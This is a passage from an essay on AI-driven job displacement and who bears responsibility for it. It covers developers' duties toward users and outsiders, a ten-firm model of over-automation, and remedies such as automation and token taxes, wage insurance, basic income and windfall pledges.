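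Großmann replies that this only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. That is true, but people have more experience with the second problem, since legislatures and courts deal with it all the time. It is still unclear who would speak for Lena, who hasn't entered her profession yet, or for the document reviewers in Manila.

General principles also leave a lot undecided. "Give fair weight to people who lose their work" could justify automating 35 per cent of jobs, or 10 per cent, or 66.5 per cent with generous retraining. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that someone always has to interpret such principles, and that many of the resulting choices show up only in the pattern of a model's replies once people are using it. An audit that relies on a fixed set of sample answers can therefore miss them. *AI Alignment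 at Your Discretion* (2025) describes a similar gap in training, where the people who judge which of two replies better fits the principles have wide discretion that nobody scrutinises. A few dozen raters might decide in practice what a principle about jobs means, even if a representative assembly had spent a year agreeing on it.

### A duty to watch the combined effects

Someone therefore has to look at a model's replies as a whole, and the developer is best placed to do so. Lange bases a duty to do this on the law governing fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must act in the interests of someone who depends on them. Users come to rely on an AI assistant over months, while its developer controls how it behaves and can change it at any time. Lange concludes that the developer owes users loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

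A developer's duty of care includes a duty to look for harm. Someone whose delusions grow slightly with each conversation can't see the change, but the developer could see the pattern in data from many users. According to Lange, a developer that could look for such patterns and doesn't has breached its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm. If the developer claims that monitoring would be too expensive, independent reviewers should check the claim.

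This kind of duty would be useful for job losses, but Lange's version doesn't protect Lena or Martin. The developer owes the duty to users, for harms to users, and loyalty forbids sacrificing their interests to those of third parties. Recommending 35 per cent to a firm for its workers' sake would therefore breach it. The firms' interests also conflict, since each would like the system to recommend 35 per cent to its nine rivals and 66.5 per cent to itself. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

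Negligence is a better basis for a duty to outsiders, because it isn't limited to a developer's own users, though a court might still find no legal duty. Developers can clearly study combined use. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions of its programming tool, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people, using a method designed to preserve privacy. The constitution, by Askell and colleagues, notes that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation doesn't reveal, and can use them to write more specific guidelines for Claude.

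Usage data would show that ten firms asked about automating jobs and what advice they got, but the developer would have to combine it with payroll records or surveys to learn whether the staff found other work. The developer would also be looking into its customers' confidential plans, and Lange accepts that a duty to know gives developers more power over users. Where several developers share a market, each has data on only part of it. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, suggest industry-wide reporting of incidents and perhaps AI agents that monitor other agents on behalf of the public. Both would help, though a firm that leaves its junior posts empty is unlikely to report this as an incident.

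### The developer as the missing agent

When each of the ten firms has its own adviser, nobody decides that 6,650 people should lose their jobs. If one model advises all ten, a single company, the model's developer, shapes the total. The developer has a procedure for making decisions, can find out what its model recommends across the market, and can change the recommendation. These are roughly the conditions List and Pettit set for holding a group responsible. Once the developer knows the pattern, leaving the advice at 66.5 per cent is also a choice, so it can't excuse itself by saying that nobody chose the outcome.

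The firms are still responsible for their own decisions, since they could ignore the advice. But Lena now has someone to question about the market as a whole.

The developer would also have a worrying amount of power. If all ten firms follow the same recommendation, any figure between 3.5 and 66.5 per cent leaves each of them earning at least as much as it would with its own adviser. The developer could therefore choose any number of job losses from 350 to 6,650 without giving any firm reason to complain about its profits. Moving from the top of that range to the bottom would give workers about $220 million a year and cost customers about $110 million. Many people would approve of that change, but nobody has authorised a software company to make the decision. Askell and colleagues judge the legitimacy of power partly by whether it is open and subject to outside checks, and a shared recommendation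 that the developer set in secret would fail both tests.

So although the developer is answerable for the total, it isn't entitled to set that total at whatever level it thinks best. We can reasonably expect it to find out how its model affects the market, publish the results without exposing individual clients, and warn the people who do have authority over employment policy. In the meantime, its model can give each firm honest advice and mention cheap ways to protect staff.

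Developers can act alone more freely when they don't have to choose between workers and customers. A vendor whose screening software wrongly rejects the same good applicants at 156 employers can correct the error without telling any of them how many people to hire. A developer can sometimes reduce overcrowding alone too. When Anthropic asked agents to get computing jobs through a system with limited capacity, they made 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117. If one developer's agents were flooding the law firms in Lena's city with applications, the developer could limit how fast they apply. Its users as a group would lose little, since the firms stop reading after 200 applications, and Lena might get hers read.

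A developer's responsibility for the total number of jobs lost depends on its market share. A developer that gives the advice that is best for its clients as a group can save 3,150 jobs if it advises all ten firms, but only 700 if it advises five. If ten developers each advise one firm, each can truthfully say that it gave its client the best advice available, and again nobody has decided how many jobs will be lost.

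## Choosing a remedy that fits the ground of responsibility

Ten AI developers that each give honest advice to one firm have done nothing they should have to compensate Lena for. They might still owe something, because carelessness is only one of several grounds for making people pay or act, and each ground suits a different remedy.

| Ground | Whom it applies to | Fitting remedy | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
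| Fault | Anyone who was careless or broke a rule | Compensation | A lawsuit over hiring software |
| Contribution without fault | Everyone who takes part in the activity | A levy on the activity | A tax on AI use |
| Benefit | Anyone who gained | A tax on gains | A public stake in AI companies |
| Capacity | Those who can afford to help, through the state | General taxation | Wage insurance |
| Role | People whose position lets them help | Changed conduct | Retraining by employers |

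Compensation suits fault because it makes the careless party put the victim back where she would have been without the carelessness. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools had discriminated against him in more than a hundred job applications. If he proved it, damages would be the natural remedy. Martin has less evidence, because his firm needn't publish its reasons for replacing him. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a House bill that would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Those reports might give Martin some evidence, but they wouldn't help Lena, because nobody laid her off.

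Charging people a levy doesn't imply that they did anything wrong. Careful drivers pay petrol tax just as careless ones do. In August 2026 three members of the House introduced a bill to tax AI companies on either their AI revenue or the value of the tokens (small units of data) that their models process, whichever raises more. The rates start at 3 per cent of revenue and 2 per cent of token value, and they rise once unemployment passes 5 per cent. The money would fund new jobs in fields such as house-building and elder care. A drawback of linking the rates to unemployment is that a banking crisis would also raise the tax on AI companies that had done nothing to cause it.

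If the ground is benefit, the tax should fall on whoever gained. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-off 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them. Half of Anthropic, at its valuation of about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, would be worth about $2,200 for each American. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) also want the public to co-own AI, and think a tax is the best way to secure this. But employers and their customers gain from AI too. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg 2026) reports that Amodei has suggested a higher tax on all capital gains, which would at least reach the employers' shareholders.

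General taxation divides the cost according to ability to pay, and nobody has to prove who caused the loss. It could fund wage insurance, which Amodei also supports. This insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. If it replaced half, Martin, whose pay fell from $50,000 to $32,000, would get $9,000 a year.

When responsibility comes from a person's role, the remedy should be a change in conduct. A managing partner who could move Martin to another post should try that before paying him to leave. A bill by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give employers a tax credit for 30 per cent of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. But it covers subjects such as prompt engineering, which may not be what a displaced paralegal needs.

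### Six policies in the ten-firm case

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assess whether each of six policies would stop competing firms from automating more than is good for the firms' owners as a group. The table applies their formulas to the ten-firm case.

| Policy | Jobs the firms automate | Best number for the owners jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,650 | 3,500 |
| Retraining that raises recovered pay from 30 to 50 per cent | 6,750 | 4,500 |
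| Basic income | 6,650 | 3,500 |
| Tax on profits | 6,650 | 3,500 |
| A fifth of profits for staff | 6,615 | 3,500 |
| Agreement among nine of the firms | 4,130 | 3,500 |
| Automation tax of $15,750 per job | 3,500 | 3,500 |

A policy changes a firm's choice only if it changes what the firm gains by automating one more job. Basic income adds the same amount to the firm's sales whether or not it automates that job. Automating 66.5 per cent of jobs instead of 35 per cent raises the firm's profit by $2.48 million. A 20 per cent tax on profits reduces that gain to $1.98 million, so the firm still does it. Profit-sharing helps slightly because staff spend some of the money at the ten firms, but even if staff received all the profits, the firms would automate 6,364 jobs. Each member of the agreement would earn more by leaving it, despite the agreement's good results in the table.

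The automation tax works because it charges each firm for the share of the lost sales, ℓ, that falls on its nine rivals:

ℓ(1 − 1/N) = $17,500 × 9/10 = $15,750 per automated job.

The firm's gain from automating a job, before integration, falls from $33,250 to $17,500. It therefore stops at 17,500/50,000, or 35 per cent.

Despite the extra automation, retraining reduces the workers' total loss from $232.75 million a year to $168.75 million. The tax reduces it to $122.5 million and raises about $55 million.

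The owners gain from the tax only if they get that $55 million back. Otherwise, compared with a world without automation, each firm goes from a gain of $0.58 million to a loss of $2.45 million. The money could instead exactly compensate customers for higher prices, or give each displaced worker $15,750, a little under half of what she lost. If the levy is justified because firms contributed to the workers' losses, the workers have the best claim to the money.

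Paying them, however, would lower the efficient tax to about $10,900, because they would spend part of the money at the ten firms and each automated job would cost rivals less. At that rate, the firms would automate about 46 per cent of jobs.

### The case against an automation tax

The $15,750 figure depends on workers spending half their income at the ten firms. Workers spend almost none of their income at the law firms in Lena's city, so the tax on those firms is close to zero. If displaced workers ended up earning 120 per cent of their old pay, the formula would give a subsidy of $4,500 per automated job. The formula measures harm to other firms' sales, so anyone who wants to tax law firms for Lena's sake needs an argument about fairness.

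Automated jobs are also hard to count for tax purposes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think tax authorities could use payroll records and audits of what firms buy. That might work when a firm dismisses half its staff and buys software in the same month. But Lena's firms dismissed nobody, and a new firm that has never employed a paralegal has no record of replacing one.

Taxing tokens avoids this problem, because AI companies already count them to bill their customers, as a piece in The American Prospect points out. But the tax would also fall on a paralegal who uses AI to do better work. At the rates in the House bill, it would also have little effect on firms' choices. Suppose the whole $15,000 that a firm pays for AI to do one job goes to an AI company, which passes on a 3 per cent tax in full. The cost rises by $450, and each of the ten firms automates 656 jobs instead of 665. To match the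 efficient rate, the tax would have to more than double the price of AI. At its starting rates, the bill would therefore mainly raise money.

Taxing automation may also mean giving up useful technology. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that the efficient tax is higher when AI produces more per job than a person does, because firms then also automate to take customers from one another. But they acknowledge that their measure, which counts only money, understates what consumers gain when each dollar buys more. Under their formula, the tax could therefore be highest where AI benefits consumers most.

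Firms might also move the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a border charge like those some governments use for carbon. Such a charge is easier to apply to steel than to a legal document drafted by a computer abroad.

A more modest case for a tax doesn't depend on the model. The economist Raghuram Rajan points out in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* that American firms pay social security contributions for workers but not for AI. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Gates made a similar complaint in August. The contribution on a $50,000 salary is $3,100. With an equal charge on each automated job, each of the ten firms would automate 603 jobs instead of 665. Although the contribution pays for a pension, which software doesn't need, it still makes the worker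 more expensive to employ. Rajan would start with a low token tax and raise it gradually to avoid holding back useful AI.

### Whether basic income is fair

Basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, does not reduce automation in the model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still see a place for it alongside the tax, because it raises living standards. It may also make the rules easier to justify to the people who lose out under them. Lena would receive it without having to show that she was one of the 19 people who would otherwise have had a post, and she could live on it while she retrained.

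The main difficulty is cost. Paying $10,000 a year to about 270 million American adults would cost $2.7 trillion before taxes recovered any of it, and most of the money would go to people whom AI hasn't harmed. That is hard to defend on present evidence of job losses, but it would be easier if AI permanently reduced the demand for work, which is the situation Amodei has in mind when he suggests such payments.

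In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, Santens (2026) accepts the automation tax but disputes the paper's treatment of basic income. He would let firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for example through lower prices or a four-day week at full pay. The exemption for lower prices seems too generous, because competition already makes the ten firms cut their prices and lower prices don't help a displaced worker much.

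### What people would insure against

Parr offers a way to decide, without finding anyone at fault, how much protection the state owes people. He adapts an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and imagines that everyone has the same amount to spend on insurance and can buy it on the same terms. They know how likely the average person is to lose a job to a machine, but not their own risk. Parr thinks people should have at least the protection they would have bought in this situation. Since nobody can work this out for each individual, a government could provide what the average person would have chosen and collect the premiums through taxes.

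Suppose one person in twenty will lose $18,000 a year, as Martin did. Insuring the whole loss would cost each person $900 a year, and insuring half of it would cost $450. If most people would pay the $450, Martin has a claim to $9,000 a year, even if nobody wronged him and even though he earns well above Hayek's minimum.

Most people would insure more than their income, because they also value work for the skills they use, the people they meet and the standing it gives them. Parr therefore expects them to choose retraining and policies that create jobs as well as unemployment benefits. He adds in a footnote that basic income would probably be popular too, partly because people could spend it on retraining. He doubts that many would choose an automation tax unless automation became much faster than it was in 2022, because it would mean giving up cheaper goods and more pleasant work. He also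 treats the insurance as a minimum that a government might have reason to exceed for the sake of other values, such as self-respect.

Parr assumed that workers with low and medium skills faced the greatest risk. The payroll evidence now points to young people in office jobs, but this doesn't damage his argument, because the people buying the insurance don't know which group they belong to. Someone who didn't know whether she was about to start her career would want insurance against never getting a first job, so the argument supports covering Lena as well as Martin. A more serious weakness is that we have to guess what people would buy, and few would pay for retraining that didn't work.

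### What happened to workers displaced by trade

The United States tried something similar in 1962, when Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs because of imports. The programme paid for retraining and gave workers an income while they studied. Later, workers aged 50 or over who took a worse-paid job could instead get half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. If the programme had covered jobs lost to AI and Martin was old enough, he would have received $9,000 in the first year and $1,000 in the second.

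Studies disagree about how well the retraining worked. A 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor found that participants earned less than similar displaced workers four years after losing their jobs. The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared people whose applications were assigned by chance to lenient or strict officials. Those who got help because their official was lenient earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Hyman's result is more convincing because people who choose retraining may have worse prospects to begin with, and his method reduces that bias. It suggests that retraining can be worth covering through insurance, but that people may need it more than once.

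The programme's greater failure was reaching so few people. Workers had to apply as a group and show that trade had contributed to their job losses. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that in places exposed to Chinese imports, spending on disability benefits rose many times more than spending on the programme. In July 2022 Congress let the programme lapse for new groups of workers.

A version for AI would probably reach even fewer people if it kept the requirement to prove the cause. Imports leave customs records, but a job that a law firm never advertised leaves no such record, and Lena had no colleagues to apply with. It would be better to keep the training and wage insurance and drop that requirement. Parr's argument supports this, since he doesn't treat unemployment caused by technology as morally different from other kinds.

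### What governments and companies had proposed by late 2026

Most of the federal measures that Osmonbekov described in September were still proposals. Senator Ron Wyden wanted to change data centre taxes and spend some of the revenue on displaced workers. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to tax AI companies based partly on their data centres' energy use. The bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would improve official figures on AI-related layoffs and study a rapid retraining scheme. U.S. Congress records show that the token tax bill went to two House committees. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

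Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* matches measures to three levels of unemployment. At about 5 per cent, it recommends training grants, wage insurance and incentives for firms to keep their staff. At 10 per cent, the priority is more generous unemployment insurance. At unprecedented levels, the government might need basic income or a public fund that owns shares. Anthropic says it is willing to help pay for these measures, and has committed $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to an early-career fellowship.

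Both the House bill and Anthropic's plan rely mainly on the unemployment rate, which can miss losses like Lena's. If she gives up on law and becomes a care assistant, she counts as employed. Anthropic recognises part of this problem and wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income as well.

Rajan's proposal comes closer to changing what employers do. He suggests a tax credit for training workers, a third of which the employer could use each year that the worker stays employed, even at another firm. A $3,000 credit would pay out $1,000 a year for three years. This gives the employer a reason to choose training that leads to a job, but it too does nothing for people whom no firm has hired.

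### Promises to give money away

AI companies and their founders have also offered to share their gains voluntarily. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. Their provisional scale works like income tax:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band that the company donates |
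|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company that has promised to share very large profits earns $5 trillion in 2060 and donates $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. A company with a 1 per cent chance of earning that much could sign the promise today at an expected cost of about $650 million, roughly one and a half times what the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The promise is easiest to obtain while nobody knows which company will become that rich.

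But the clause would do little about ordinary job losses. World output is now about $120 trillion, so a company earning $200 billion a year would donate only $800 million. The ten firms in the model displace 6,650 people but would donate nothing, because their profits are ordinary.

The pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80 per cent of their equity currently involves far more money. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports an estimate that the pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the November offering price of $83 a share. They were worth about $131 billion at the end of the first day's trading and $118 billion two trading days later. The last figure would be enough to pay Martin's $9,000 to 13 million people for a year. But the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled who will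 get the money or when.

Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. This commitment is firmer than the founders' pledge because the shares are already in the fund. The company has said the fund might help workers, but ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reported in October that AI companies had not decided who would choose the beneficiaries of such plans.

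These gifts could do a lot of good, but they are a poor way to meet an obligation. If the founders owe part of their gains to people who lost from the same process, they shouldn't be free to change their minds about giving, and Martin should have some say in how the money is used. A tax gives him that say through his vote, and a law on wage insurance would give him a claim he could enforce. Like a tax on profits, gifts out of wealth also leave employers with the same reasons to automate.

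O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but they defend the clause partly because companies can sign it without waiting for a political majority, and partly because the money can go to people in other countries. That matters for the document reviewers in Manila, who are unlikely to receive anything from an American tax but could benefit from a fund that included them.
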